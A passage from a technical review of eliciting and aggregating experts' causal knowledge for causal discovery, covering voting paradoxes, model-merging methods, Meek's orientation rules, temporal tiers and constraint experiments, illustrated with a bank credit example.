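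*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg et al., 2020) tested BARD over five weeks. It randomly assigned 198 people to 25 BARD teams of six to nine, and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software. The individuals also received training in pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. Teams and individuals wrote reports on the same three problems, and six markers who didn't know which reports came from teams scored them against a list of correct answers and observations.

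The problems contained known traps. Problem B involved "explaining away". If a lawn is wet and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it, the wet lawn makes the sprinkler more likely, but learning that it rained should make the sprinkler less likely again. Problem C involved pieces of evidence that tend to be wrong for the same reasons, so the second adds less than it seems to.

| Problem | Teams, mean score | Individuals, mean score | Maximum |
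|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 3.5 | 13 |
| B, part 1 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 18 |
| B, part 2 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 16 |
| C, part 1 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 22 |
| C, part 2 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 16 |

Korb and colleagues divide the gap between the groups by the standard deviation of the individuals' scores. The results are 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 for the three problems, which are very large effects for a method of this kind. About half of the participants in each condition dropped out before the end, but Korb and colleagues give good reasons to think this doesn't explain the gap. One is that the gap didn't grow as more people left.

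It is less clear why the teams did better, because they had both more people and better software, and nobody tested teams with ordinary software. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* describes an earlier experiment by the same project, which gave the BARD software to 29 people working alone and compared them with 30 who did without it. Korb and colleagues report that the lone BARD users earned 48% of the available points and their comparison group 32%. In the later experiment, the teams earned 41% and the individuals 17%. Korb and colleagues take the wider gap in the later experiment as some evidence that working in groups helps. But the gap was wider because the comparison group did worse, and the teams scored lower than the earlier lone users. This doesn't show that groups are a hindrance either, because the earlier participants worked in a laboratory for performance bonuses and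 one of the three problems was different.

These results are also difficult to apply to a bank. The markers scored written reports rather than causal graphs, and the problems supplied all the probabilities and had correct answers, whereas a credit team has to supply the probabilities itself and has no correct answers to check against.

A smaller experiment, reported by Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues in *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, did look at the graphs. People with some BARD experience drew graphs for two problems. For each problem, they then saw six other people's graphs, rated them on a seven-point scale and could revise their own. The revised graphs were closer to the correct ones than the first attempts. The graphs with the highest ratings were better still, and rating seemed quicker and easier than revising. This is better evidence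 for using Delphi on causal graphs than the larger experiment, but the researchers had selected the six graphs in advance, and a real group might have worse ones to look at.

### Drawing the graph with statistics in view

Kling proposes that an expert and a statistician build the graph together, using the data as they go. They name the outcomes they care about and the decisions that might affect those outcomes, list possible causes, and gather data. The statistician calculates the correlation between each pair of variables. The expert gives each pair a direction, or says there is no causal relation, and scores each arrow for confidence.

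The statistician then fits a set of equations to the graph and writes the estimated strength of the effect and its p-value beside each arrow. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if there were no effect. When many arrows are tested, some will pass by chance, so Kling adjusts the p-values to limit the share of false arrows among those that pass, using the expert's confidence scores as weights. A second diagram shows whether the fitted graph reproduces the correlations in the data. The statistician and the expert discuss whatever doesn't fit, change the graph and repeat.

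In Kling's example, a wind farm operator has to decide how fast to let a turbine turn. Kling simulated 20,000 observations and imagined an expert who is certain that bearing wear affects the turbine's speed. The arrow from wear to speed is false, because Kling generated the speeds from the wind alone, and the fitted effect is practically zero. Yet the effect is statistically significant, so anyone relying only on the p-value would have kept the arrow. With this much data, the expert and the statistician would do better to look at the estimated strength of the effect first.

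Kling doesn't test the procedure with real experts. The procedure also has a weakness, because the expert sees the correlations before drawing any arrows. A credit officer who has just learned that income and default are correlated is more likely to believe in an arrow between them, and the same data will then seem to confirm that belief. Asking for the arrows and scores before showing any statistics would avoid this without extra work.

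### Overconfidence, anchoring and silence

Overconfident people treat likely things as nearly certain and unlikely things as nearly impossible. Lin and colleagues asked 20 people to score the causal relations in Asia, an eight-variable textbook graph about lung disease. Some participants nearly always gave scores near the extremes, while others' scores varied a lot from question to question. Such confidence doesn't show that someone is right, and Lin and colleagues recommend modelling confidence and accuracy separately.

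Organisers can check whether people's confidence is justified by including some questions whose answers they already know. If the bank once raised card limits for a random selection of customers, it knows how higher limits affect utilisation, and it can see how often officers who say they are certain get such questions right. Discussion may also reduce overconfidence. Korb and colleagues point out that their software combines people's probabilities correctly but doesn't correct overconfidence in those probabilities. They have more hope that critical debate will. Their experiment couldn't test this, because participants didn't have to estimate any probabilities.

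Anchoring means relying too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. In causal discovery, the obvious risk comes from showing experts a graph that an algorithm has already drawn. Checking a graph is quicker than drawing one, but an expert who starts from the algorithm's graph may accept arrows they would never have thought of and fail to notice what is missing. In the depression project that Bang and colleagues cite, experts found several of the algorithm's arrows plausible. They may have learned something from the data, or they may just have been inclined to agree with the graph.

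The usual remedy for anchoring is to have experts answer privately first, as BARD requires. causaLens' workflow also collects the experts' knowledge before the algorithm runs. Bolger and colleagues found that people can improve on a private first graph after seeing others, but their experiment had no group that saw the other graphs first, so it doesn't measure how much anchoring this order prevents. A bank could run a simple check by mixing the algorithm's arrows with some that it didn't propose, including a few reversed ones. If the experts find those equally plausible, their approval is little evidence that the algorithm's arrows are correct.

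Links that an expert leaves blank are easier to overlook. Lin and colleagues imagine a lung specialist who knows all about smoking and symptoms but nothing about travel, and who leaves the link between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis blank. Software that treats the blank as "no arrow" will record that travel has no effect on tuberculosis. Kling's wind-farm example has the same problem, since it automatically gives a score of 0 to any arrow the expert doesn't draw. In the simulation, wear on the bearings slightly reduces the energy output, but the imaginary expert draws no arrow for it. The effect is too small to show up even in 20,000 observations, so the statistical analysis doesn't correct the omission.

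Lin and colleagues distinguish between adding arrows to an empty graph and deleting them from a full one. Adding is quicker, and people find it easier to list what they know than to rule out everything else, but a missing arrow could be one the expert rejected or one they never considered. Deleting makes each absence deliberate but requires many more decisions. A compromise is to let people add arrows and then review the pairs they left unconnected, with a "don't know" option. The formal methods of Lin and colleagues, Vashishtha and colleagues and *Causal Preference Elicitation* all lack this option. They allow only an arrow in either direction or no arrow, so an expert who doesn't know still has to choose one.

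Leaving a true arrow out of the graph can hide discrimination from an audit. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) simulated credit applicants and built in direct discrimination by gender. They then measured the share of predictions that would change if an applicant's gender changed and could affect the prediction only along forbidden routes. With the correct graph, the share was 43%. Without the arrow from gender to the credit outcome, it fell to 1.2%, well below their 5% limit, so the discriminatory model would have passed the audit. Adding a superfluous arrow changed the share only slightly, to 44.5%. At least for this purpose, the false arrows that come from asking about pairs are less dangerous than true arrows that nobody mentions.

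Kareem and Çeliktaş also asked two experts separately which variables directly affect the credit outcome. The experts' agreement scores were 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which of those a lender may use, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Asking separately helps reveal omissions, because if only one expert lists an arrow, the organisers can ask the other whether they left it out deliberately.

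## Combining experts who disagree

Experts who answer separately will sometimes disagree, and somebody then has to turn their answers into one graph. The obvious method is to vote, but voting can fail even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three people at the lender each put income, card utilisation and default in causal order:

- The credit officer chooses income, utilisation, default. People on low incomes run up their cards and then stop paying.
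- The debt collector chooses utilisation, default, income. Card debt leads to default, and a default on someone's record keeps them out of better-paid jobs.
- The branch manager chooses default, income, utilisation. People who default miss out on better jobs and then live off their cards.

Two of the three experts put income before utilisation, two put utilisation before default, and two put default before income. Deciding each pair by majority gives income → utilisation → default → income, which is a loop and therefore not a causal graph. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

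Three people who ordered three variables at random would produce a loop in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 6%. Twelve variables contain 220 groups of three, so random orders would give about 12 loops on average. Real experts agree far more often than people choosing at random, but even competent experts can still produce loops. *Expert Graphs* (2021) constructs a medical example in which the experts know their own areas perfectly but none has studied all three causes, and combining their opinions produces a circular ranking.

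### Repairing the vote

One repair is to add arrows one at a time, starting with the best supported, and reject any that would close a loop. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) combines graphs roughly this way. At the lender, however, each of the three arrows has two votes, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which one the software drops. The lender would get one of three possible graphs and could not give its regulator a good reason for using that one over the others.

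Another fix is to require more than a majority. *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation* (2026) proves that a high enough threshold rules out loops. No individual's graph contains a whole loop, so each person supports at most L − 1 of the arrows in a loop of length L, and the average support for those arrows is at most 1 − 1/L. With p variables, no loop can be longer than p, so keeping only arrows with support above 1 − 1/p is enough. For the lender, each arrow needs more than two-thirds support, and all three fail. With 12 variables, each arrow needs more than eleven-twelfths, so a panel of up to 12 people must be unanimous. One expert's oversight could then remove a true arrow, and in the simulated credit audit a missing arrow was enough to hide discrimination.

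The combined graph also depends on how the organisers count votes. Suppose nine people consider a pair of variables. Four draw no arrow, three draw one in one direction and two draw one in the other. If the most popular answer wins, the graph has no arrow. *Bootstrap aggregation and confidence measures to improve time series causal discovery* (2023), which combines graphs that an algorithm draws from resampled data, also describes voting in two steps, first on whether the variables are linked and then on the direction. With this method, the same nine people would vote five to four for a link and three to two for a direction, so the graph would include an arrow that only three of them drew.

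### An impossibility theorem

These problems aren't peculiar to majority voting. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, consider rules for turning several people's causal graphs into one. They set four conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works whatever causal graphs people submit.
- **Acyclicity.** The result never contains a loop.
- **Unbiasedness.** Whether the result includes an arrow depends only on who drew that arrow, and the rule treats "arrow" and "no arrow" alike.
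- **Non-dictatorship.** The rule doesn't simply copy one person's graph.

With three or more variables, no rule meets all four conditions. A group of people is decisive if the rule adopts an arrow when exactly those people draw it. (The other conditions ensure that the same groups are decisive for every arrow.) Because the rule treats yes and no alike, either a group or everyone outside it is decisive, but not both. Any three decisive groups must have a member in common. Otherwise, one group could draw A→B, another B→C and the third C→A without anyone drawing a loop, and the rule would adopt all three arrows. The people who belong to both of two decisive groups therefore also form a decisive group. If they didn't, everyone else would be decisive, and the three groups would have no member in common. Repeating this step shrinks the decisive group until only one person is left, and that person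 is a dictator.

A bank therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Universal domain is usually the easiest to give up. If everybody first accepts the same causal order, all the arrows they submit run forwards, so the winning arrows can't form a loop. This is another reason to ask for an order before asking for arrows, although it doesn't help people who disagree about the order. The high threshold gives up equal treatment of yes and no votes, and adding arrows one at a time makes the inclusion of one arrow depend on votes about others. Letting the best-informed specialist decide each arrow can still produce a loop, because three specialists can contribute one arrow each.

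Bradley and colleagues also examine whether experts could pool their probabilities instead of their graphs, with a "broadly negative" outcome. One difficulty is that averaging can create a link that none of the experts believes in. Suppose two officers agree that owning a car and holding a store card are unrelated, but one thinks that 20% of customers have each and the other thinks 80%. The first expects 4% of customers to have both, and the second expects 64%. Averaging their figures gives 50% for each and 34% for both. If the two were unrelated, only 25% would have both, so the averaged figures imply a link.

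*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) uses a different pool, which multiplies the experts' probabilities and rescales the results. In this example, the pool gives 25% and no link. But it can create a link between two causes of a common effect if the experts disagree about how the causes combine.

### Merging compatible models

Some experts seem to disagree when they have only described different parts of the same process. One officer says that income affects utilisation, which affects default. Another says that income affects savings, which affect utilisation. They name different direct causes of utilisation, but both can be right.

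In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) work out when such models can be merged. Their models have arrows and an equation for each variable. Roughly, two models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one model gives the same causes as the other apart from added detail, and both predict the same value whenever the other shared variables are the same. The merged model takes the more detailed account of each variable, which here gives income → savings → utilisation → default. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that merging never creates a loop and that it preserves each expert's ancestral relations. The bank can also use the merged model to work out what would happen to defaults if customers saved more, which it couldn't do with either officer's model.

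Other disagreements are real. In an example that Alrajeh and colleagues take from Bradley and colleagues, an aid agency consults two experts on famine. Both think rainfall affects crop yields and yields affect famine. One says that political conflict causes famine only by reducing yields, while the other says it causes famine directly. These models are incompatible because the experts disagree about whether conflict would affect famine if yields stayed the same.

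Alrajeh and colleagues argue that their method gets around the impossibility theorem by failing only one condition, the equal treatment of yes and no, which they consider unreasonable. They also count universal domain as met, which seems generous because the method produces no merged model when experts are incompatible. Two people who consider exactly the same variables have compatible models only if their arrows are the same. The method is useful for assembling partial accounts, but the three people at the lender would still have three separate graphs.

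Many experts have partial accounts. Alrajeh and colleagues describe two models of how prisoners become radicalised. In the model for a Pennsylvania prison, disorder results from corruption, lax management and inmates' freedom to move around. In the model for Texas prisons, it results from rising inmate numbers, deprivation and the use of inmates to keep order. All six causes may matter. A weaker definition of compatibility allows the models to be merged, but the merged model has gaps because neither expert has said what happens when causes from both models change together. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) develops another definition of compatibility for experts who disagree because they focus on different things.

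Splitting a large model into parts also helps, because experts can then agree on some parts while they argue about others. Alrajeh and colleagues do this for the case of Peter Connelly, a child in England who died in 2007 after prolonged abuse. Each expert in the inquiry knew about one area, such as the police, the courts or social services. The parts must follow a causal order, so social services had to appear twice, before and after the courts, because their visit to the family affected whether there was a court hearing, and the hearing affected whether the child went on the protection register. A bank would have the same problem with its cards team, which sets a customer's credit limit before any missed payment and may cut it afterwards.

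When models remain incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues ask the decision-maker how likely each expert is to be right and use the answers to calculate a probability for each possible merger. Their famine example adds a third expert, who agrees with the second and also thinks that government corruption contributes to the conflict. If the agency gives the three experts a 40%, 60% and 50% chance of being right, the chance that conflict directly causes famine is 86%.

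The calculation assumes that the experts are right or wrong independently of each other. If the third expert learned about the conflict only from the second, the agency should leave the third out, and the result falls from 86% to 69%. The result also depends heavily on who chooses the starting probabilities. If the agency's director raises the first expert's starting probability from 40% to 80%, the result falls from 86% to 50%.

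### Weighting answers by reliability

Lin and colleagues distinguish two statistical approaches. In the first, the analyst works out a complete graph for each expert and then merges the graphs. This is simple and lets the analyst handle each expert separately, but it discards information about what each expert was unsure of. In the second, the analyst keeps the individual answers and models each as the product of two factors, one for the expert's characteristics and the other for the question's difficulty. The software then looks for the graph that best explains all the answers together. This requires more computing because there are more quantities to estimate.

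Keeping individual answers rather than voting on finished graphs matters when experts know different things. Suppose five experts draw graphs. Two draw an arrow from divorce to default, and the other three never thought about divorce. A majority vote on the finished graphs deletes the arrow. An analyst who keeps the individual answers can record that both experts who considered the question said yes, if the other three could leave it blank.

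Weighting experts by their reliability can overturn a majority vote. In a simplified example, a specialist who gets 90% of questions about causal arrows right says that there is an arrow, while two generalists who each get 60% right say there isn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the experts make mistakes independently, the specialist's answer multiplies the odds of an arrow by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each generalist's answer divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The resulting odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. It would take six generalists to outweigh the specialist. On a harder question, where the specialist is right 70% of the time and the two generalists 55%, the probability is only 61%.

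It is hard to find out how reliable each expert is. A bank can test experts on questions it already knows the answers to, but it will have few of these. Otherwise, software has to infer reliability partly from how often experts agree with each other, so a lone expert who is right will look unreliable.

Lin and colleagues sort experts into five types by how much they know, how accurate and confident they are, and whether they answer in good faith. The lending examples here are invented.

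| Type | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows the whole graph and makes no mistakes | Nobody; the type is a theoretical benchmark |
| Perfect but incomplete | Draws no false arrows but misses some true ones | A fraud analyst who knows all about stolen cards and nothing about job loss |
| Imperfect | Knows a lot but makes some mistakes | A credit officer who reverses an arrow between utilisation and missed payments |
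| Uncertain | Lacks confidence in any answer | A new debt collector who hedges everything |
| Bad actor | Answers carelessly or tries to mislead | A manager who claims that the manager's own project reduced defaults |

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that most people are a mixture of types. The types are a conceptual scheme. They illustrate it with simulated scores and didn't derive it by measuring the 20 participants in their study of the Asia graph.

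Nearly all of those participants agreed about some pairs of variables, but they were split on others. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the participants were right, so the study does not show that a group does better than its best member.

Their results on aggregation come from five simulated experts instead: one good, three moderate and one poor. These experts compared pairs of variables in Alarm, a standard medical graph with 37 variables, and in a random graph with 100. Averaging their answers partly revealed the true causal order, which became clearer as comparisons rose from 20 to 100. The larger graph needed more comparisons. For Alarm, giving more weight to the more accurate experts produced a clearer order with less uncertainty. This is encouraging because the experts compared only a fraction of Alarm's 666 pairs. But the researchers had decided in advance how good each expert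 was, and a bank would have to find this out for its own experts.

Lin and colleagues also cite a project in which about 100 participants built a causal network of 394 variables. Crowds can evidently produce large graphs, but the arrows may be wrong, and few organisations could check more than 77,000 pairs of variables.

### Disagreements that a vote should not settle

Before holding a vote, the organisers should check that people really disagree. The credit officer, the debt collector and the branch manager may all be right about different months. Low income in January can raise utilisation in February, which leads to default in March. The default can then keep the borrower from getting a better job in June and push utilisation up again in July. Once the variables have dates, all three accounts fit into one graph without a loop.

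Voting works best when people make different mistakes. If five experts are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 21 experts, it is right about 97% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes because they learned from the same training manual, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many vote. Credit officers are especially prone to shared errors because none of them sees how rejected applicants would have repaid, so the bank learns little from asking more of them. The bank should ask what each answer is based on and count independent sources of evidence instead of people.

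Participants may also answer strategically. Suppose four officers score an arrow at +2 on a scale from −10 to 10, and a manager who believes the score should be −4 enters −10 instead. The exaggeration moves the average from +0.8 to −0.4, which reverses the arrow. The median is +2 in both cases, so it is safer than the average. Under a rule that requires unanimity, the manager wouldn't need to exaggerate, since a single "no" removes any arrow. Lin and colleagues suggest that contradictions among someone's answers can help expose bad actors. That may catch careless people, but it won't catch a manager whose answers are consistent.

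Differences in rank can distort the combined judgment even when everyone is honest. Anonymous Delphi rounds make it easier for a junior to contradict the head of risk, but seniority can still influence the result if the bank treats it as a sign of reliability when weighting the answers. The bank should base the weights on each person's record on questions with known answers. If an independent validator objects, the bank should record the objection and the evidence that resolved it, or leave the matter open, because outvoting the validator six to one does not answer the objection.

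Legal requirements also don't belong in a vote about causes. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) combines experts' models so that the result meets a fairness requirement, even if the individual models don't. This could be useful for building a model that makes decisions, but a description of borrowers produced this way would mix what the experts believe with what the bank is allowed to do.

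### Keeping several graphs

The participants don't always need to agree on one graph. They can keep the competing graphs and check whether the decision depends on which is right. In the famine example, conflict leads to famine by some route in every expert's graph, so the agency has a reason to work for peace whichever graph is right. But if it plans to protect people from the effects of conflict by supporting harvests, the dispute matters, because that would be enough only if conflict causes famine entirely through crop yields.

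The lender can do the same with the three graphs that fitted its original table. Suppose a programme would bring all 400 high-utilisation borrowers down to low utilisation at a cost of £100 each, or £40,000 in total, and each default costs the lender £1,500.

| Graph | Defaults prevented | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| I→U→D | 60 | £50,000 gain |
| I←U→D | 60 | £50,000 gain |
| I←U←D | 0 | £40,000 loss |

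For this decision, the participants only need to consider whether default comes before high utilisation. They don't need to agree on whether income affects utilisation or the other way round, because the answer wouldn't change the decision. The programme pays off on average as long as the probability of I←U←D is below 56%, so people who put it at 10% and 40% can both support the programme. If some participants think it is above 56%, a trial with randomly selected borrowers would be more useful than more discussion.

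This approach becomes unwieldy if people disagree about many arrows. Each disputed pair has three possible answers, so ten disputed pairs allow up to 59,049 combinations, though some of them contain loops. It is better to start with the decision and examine only the arrows that could change it. The comparison also can't include a graph nobody has thought of, so a result that holds across every graph compared may still be wrong if all of them leave out divorce.

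Keeping the rival graphs on record also makes it harder for a bank to choose a graph because of the legal result it gives, since a regulator can see which alternatives the bank rejected. For the utilisation programme, the record would list all three graphs, who supported each and why, and would note that the programme is a waste of money only if I←U←D is correct.

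## Entering knowledge as fixed constraints

The lender's experts disagree about a lot, but they all know that customers state their income before they receive the card. A data scientist can enter this fact into a discovery algorithm as a fixed constraint, which the algorithm must satisfy whatever the data show. A single constraint often determines the direction of other arrows that nobody asked the expert about. This saves work, but if the expert is wrong, the error can spread to those arrows too.

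### What the PC algorithm finds on its own

The PC algorithm has three stages, which Bang and colleagues set out in detail. Run on the lender's original table of 1,000 borrowers, they go like this:

1. Starting with a line between every pair of variables, the algorithm tests each pair alone, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. Income (I), utilisation (U) and default (D) are all associated with each other, so the first round deletes nothing. In the second round, income and default turn out to be independent given utilisation, so the algorithm deletes the line between them and records that utilisation separated them.
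2. It looks for colliders. Utilisation would be one only if the algorithm had separated income and default without using it, so it isn't.
3. It orients any other lines whose direction follows from the arrows it already has. Here it has none.

The result is I–U–D, two lines without arrowheads. It stands for the three graphs I→U→D, I←U→D and I←U←D. The algorithm has to assume that independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph rather than a coincidence, such as two effects that cancel exactly.

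### Meek's orientation rules

The rules for the third stage come from Meek, in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (1995), which also shows how to add arrows that people require or forbid. If two variables have a line between them, forbidding one direction amounts to requiring the other. Meek's procedure fails, and says so, if a required arrow contradicts one that the algorithm has already drawn or connects two variables that the tests separated. Otherwise it adds the arrow and applies four rules until nothing changes:

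1. If W→X, X and Y have a line between them, and W and Y don't, draw X→Y. The opposite arrow would make X a collider, and the algorithm has already found all the colliders.
2. If W→X→Y, and W and Y have a line between them, draw W→Y. The opposite arrow would close a loop.
3. Suppose W has lines to X, Y and Z, both X and Y have arrows into Z, and X and Y have no line between them. Draw W→Z. With Z→W, rule 2 would force X→W and Y→W, which would make W a new collider.
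4. Suppose W has lines to X, Y and Z, X→Y→Z, and X and Z have no line between them. Draw W→Z. With Z→W, rule 2 would force Y→W and then X→W, and W would again become a new collider.

The first three rules find every arrow that the data alone can determine. The fourth is needed once people add their own arrows. Meek proves that if the four rules leave a line without an arrow, the arrow could point either way in graphs that fit both the data and the constraints.

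Suppose the credit officer says that income affects utilisation, and the data scientist enters I→U. A line joins utilisation and default, but none joins income and default, so rule 1 applies. An arrow from default to utilisation would make utilisation a collider, which the table rules out. The algorithm therefore draws U→D, so the officer's one answer determines the direction of both arrows.

If the officer says instead that utilisation affects default, the algorithm draws U→D but leaves the line between income and utilisation open, because I→U→D and I←U→D both fit. The officer who used two facts about dates to choose among the three graphs needed only the fact that the bank recorded income before the customer had the card. That fact gives I→U, and U→D follows from it.

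The choice of question matters more in longer chains. If ten variables form a chain without colliders, ten graphs fit the data, one for each variable the arrows could start from. Suppose the true arrows run from the first variable to the tenth. An expert who supplies the first arrow settles all nine, but supplying the last arrow settles none of the others. If the expert has time for only one question, it should be about the earliest causes.

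An officer's knowledge that income affects default by some route is also enough to identify I→U→D, since the other two graphs have no route from income to default. Meek's rules can't use this knowledge directly because they work with single arrows, but other algorithms can. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) lists paths, along with arrows and variable orders, among the constraints that researchers have built into algorithms. *Causal Preference Elicitation* describes a method that translates ancestral relations into a form usable by algorithms that score one variable at a time.

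### How one wrong answer spreads

Suppose the true graph is I→U→D, but an expert insists that default drives utilisation, so the data scientist enters D→U. Rule 1 applies again, this time starting from D→U. An arrow from income to utilisation would make utilisation a collider, so the algorithm draws U→I. The resulting graph, I←U←D, has both arrows reversed, although the expert was wrong about only one.

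The software gives no warning, because I←U←D implies the same independences as the true graph and fits the data equally well. The lender would conclude that lowering utilisation has no effect on defaults, and would cancel a programme that would have prevented 60 defaults and gained the lender £50,000.

In the chain of ten variables, an expert who gets the direction of the last arrow wrong reverses all nine arrows. An expert who gets the first arrow wrong reverses only that one and leaves the other eight lines without a direction. This is another reason to ask about early causes, since a correct answer about the first arrow settles all nine, while a correct answer about the last settles only that one.

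Data can expose a wrong constraint if they settle the direction of the arrow themselves. Suppose the bank had sent a spending promotion to a random selection of customers, and the promotion affected default only through utilisation. Promotion and income would be independent across the loan book and dependent given utilisation, so the algorithm would find a collider at utilisation. Rule 1 would then give U→D, and an expert who insisted on D→U would make Meek's procedure fail. Unfortunately, people are mostly asked for help with the arrows that the data can't settle, where this protection is missing. (Checking experts against data in other ways is a subject of its own.)

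### Why tiers are cheap

An expert can sort variables into tiers with fewer decisions than it takes to judge each arrow. Sorting 12 variables into four tiers of three takes 12 decisions and forbids 54 arrows, one for every pair of variables in different tiers. Often nobody needs to make these decisions, because the timing of the measurements gives the order. Bang and Didelez (2023), in *Do we become wiser with time?*, point to studies that follow the same people for years and collect data in waves, where the order is usually beyond dispute.

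A bank has to be more careful, because an overwritten income field may hold a figure from after a default. Putting income in the first tier would then be wrong, and the error could spread like any other.

Tiers only forbid arrows, but once the tests have found a line between two variables in different tiers, that line can point only one way. Rule 1 may then orient further lines within the tiers. Bang and Didelez prove that rule 1 is the only rule needed when tiers are added to a graph that the algorithm has otherwise finished. Rules 2 to 4 guard against loops, which tiers can't create. In their example with seven variables and seven lines, the data alone orient two lines, and adding three tiers raises this to six.

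Bang and colleagues build tiers into the PC algorithm. Their version never uses a later variable to separate two earlier ones, never draws a collider that contradicts the order, and orients all lines between tiers before it applies Meek's rules. These rules can prevent a faulty test from producing a wrong graph. With a sample of 200 borrowers, the ordinary algorithm wrongly found that income and default were independent and returned I→U←D. If the data scientist puts income, utilisation and default in three successive tiers, the same faulty test still deletes the line between income and default. But the algorithm can no longer draw an arrow from default to utilisation, so it correctly returns I→U→D.

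It also matters when the algorithm uses the tiers. In one of Bang and colleagues' examples, a single mistaken test hides a collider among four variables. Applying Meek's rules straight away then produces two arrows that run back in time, whereas orienting the lines between tiers first recovers the whole true graph from the same test results.

In their simulations on random graphs with 10 to 40 variables and 100 to 10,000 cases, more detailed tiers helped the algorithm find more of the true lines with little or no loss of precision. Imposing the same tiers on a finished graph helped less and couldn't restore lines the algorithm had already deleted.

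Bang and colleagues then applied the method to data on German children from a study of diet, exercise and health. Without tiers, the algorithm drew 48 arrows, and 16 of them ran against the known order of events. With the study's three waves as tiers, only three arrows ran against that order, all within the first wave, where the tiers set no order. Tiers forbid arrows from a later wave to an earlier one, so the disappearance of those arrows isn't evidence that the rest of the graph is right. The 16 arrows are more informative, because they show that a third of what the algorithm drew without tiers was impossible.

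Adding tiers can leave more candidate graphs. In another example, the ordinary algorithm leaves three graphs and the tiered version leaves six. The ordinary algorithm's answer looks more precise only because it relies on a faulty test that the tiered version skips.

### Tiers when common causes are hidden

All of this assumes that the dataset contains every common cause. FCI, a relative of the PC algorithm, drops this assumption. It draws a double-headed arrow between two variables if they are associated only because of a hidden common cause, and an ordinary arrow if one causes the other, perhaps indirectly. Where it can't tell, it leaves the end of the arrow open.

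Andrews, Spirtes and Cooper (2020), in *On the Completeness of Causal Discovery in the Presence of Latent Confounding*, prove that if the tests make no mistakes, FCI draws every conclusion that the data and the tiers support, and all of its conclusions are true. If the user also enters even one required arrow, FCI can miss some of the conclusions that follow. In one of their examples, with four variables, the user enters that C causes D. It then follows that B causes A, but FCI leaves this open, so its output is correct but incomplete.

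The guarantee holds only if no hidden common cause links variables in different tiers, which may not be true of a lender's data. Suppose an unrecorded illness lowers the income that customers state when they apply and later raises their card spending, and income has no effect on utilisation. FCI will find a line between income and utilisation and, because they are in different tiers, will draw it as I→U, reporting an effect that doesn't exist. The officer was right that income came first, but tiers as Andrews and colleagues define them also imply that any line between tiers is causal. Their proof also assumes no selection bias, but a loan book contains only the applicants whom the bank approved.

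### How much constraints improve a graph

Constantinou and colleagues measured how much each kind of knowledge helps. They took six published graphs with 8 to 109 variables, generated datasets of 100 to a million cases from each, and gave four algorithms randomly chosen true statements about the graphs. Unlike PC, these algorithms mainly add, remove and reverse arrows for as long as this improves a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity. The experiments produced 2,590 graphs and took 41 days of computing.

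The researchers tested the accuracy of seven of their ten ways of entering knowledge. They left out the options for target variables and for decisions, which express what the user wants from a graph. F1, a measure of accuracy, is high only if the algorithm finds most of the true arrows and draws few false ones.

| Knowledge supplied | Change in F1 | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the true arrows | +60% | −2% |
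| The same pairs, without directions | +38% | +3% |
| An equal number of pairs that have no arrow | 0% | +4% |
| Tiers for half of the variables | +11% | +102% |
| The same tiers, with no arrows allowed inside a tier | +11% | +100% |
| Half of the true arrows, as a starting point only | +34% | −1% |
| All of the true arrows, as a starting point only | +50% | −18% |
| Every variable is connected to the rest | −2% | +1% |

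Required arrows appear to raise F1 by far the most, but F1 counts the arrows that the researchers supplied, so part of the gain comes from those arrows rather than from ones the algorithm found. The gain also depends on the algorithm, and ranged from 40% to 83%.

Forbidding pairs helped little because it ruled out few arrows that the algorithms would have drawn. In Alarm, the medical graph with 37 variables, the researchers forbade at most 23 of the 620 pairs that have no arrow, and the algorithms would have left most of those pairs unconnected anyway. Forbidding an arrow from the picture on the card to default also does nothing if no algorithm would have drawn it. Forbidden pairs and tiers helped more with large datasets, where the algorithms draw more arrows and therefore more false ones.

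Requiring half of the true arrows worked better on average than starting the algorithm from the complete true graph. With small datasets, the score is a poor guide to the true graph, so algorithms that started there moved away from it. For the same reason, correct constraints often made the graph more accurate while worsening its fit to small datasets. A data scientist who removes an expert's arrow because it lowers the score may therefore be making the graph less accurate.

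Constraints saved almost no time. Tiers roughly tripled the running time of two of the algorithms, mainly because the software has to check every graph for indirect routes that break the time order. Kleinegesse and colleagues found large savings, but they used a different kind of search, so a vendor's claim that human knowledge speeds up discovery may be true for only some algorithms.

### Does one correction lead to others?

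Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu (2023), in *Evaluation of Induced Expert Knowledge in Causal Structure Learning by NOTEARS*, asked whether a correct constraint also fixes mistakes elsewhere in the graph. NOTEARS is an algorithm that avoids searching through graphs one by one. It keeps a table W of weights, one for each possible arrow, and adjusts them all gradually to fit the data. To rule out loops, it requires that

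h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0,

where d is the number of variables, W∘W is the table with every weight squared, and tr adds up the diagonal. Written out as a series, h(W) is a sum of the products of squared weights around every possible loop. None of these products can be negative, so the sum is zero only if there are no loops. Experts' knowledge becomes a further condition on the table: the weight of a required arrow must stay above a threshold, and that of a forbidden arrow must stay below it.

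The researchers ran NOTEARS on data from 160 random graphs with 10 or 20 variables. After each run they corrected one randomly chosen mistake, kept the earlier corrections, and ran NOTEARS again. They compared the results with what would have happened if each correction had fixed its own mistake and changed nothing else.

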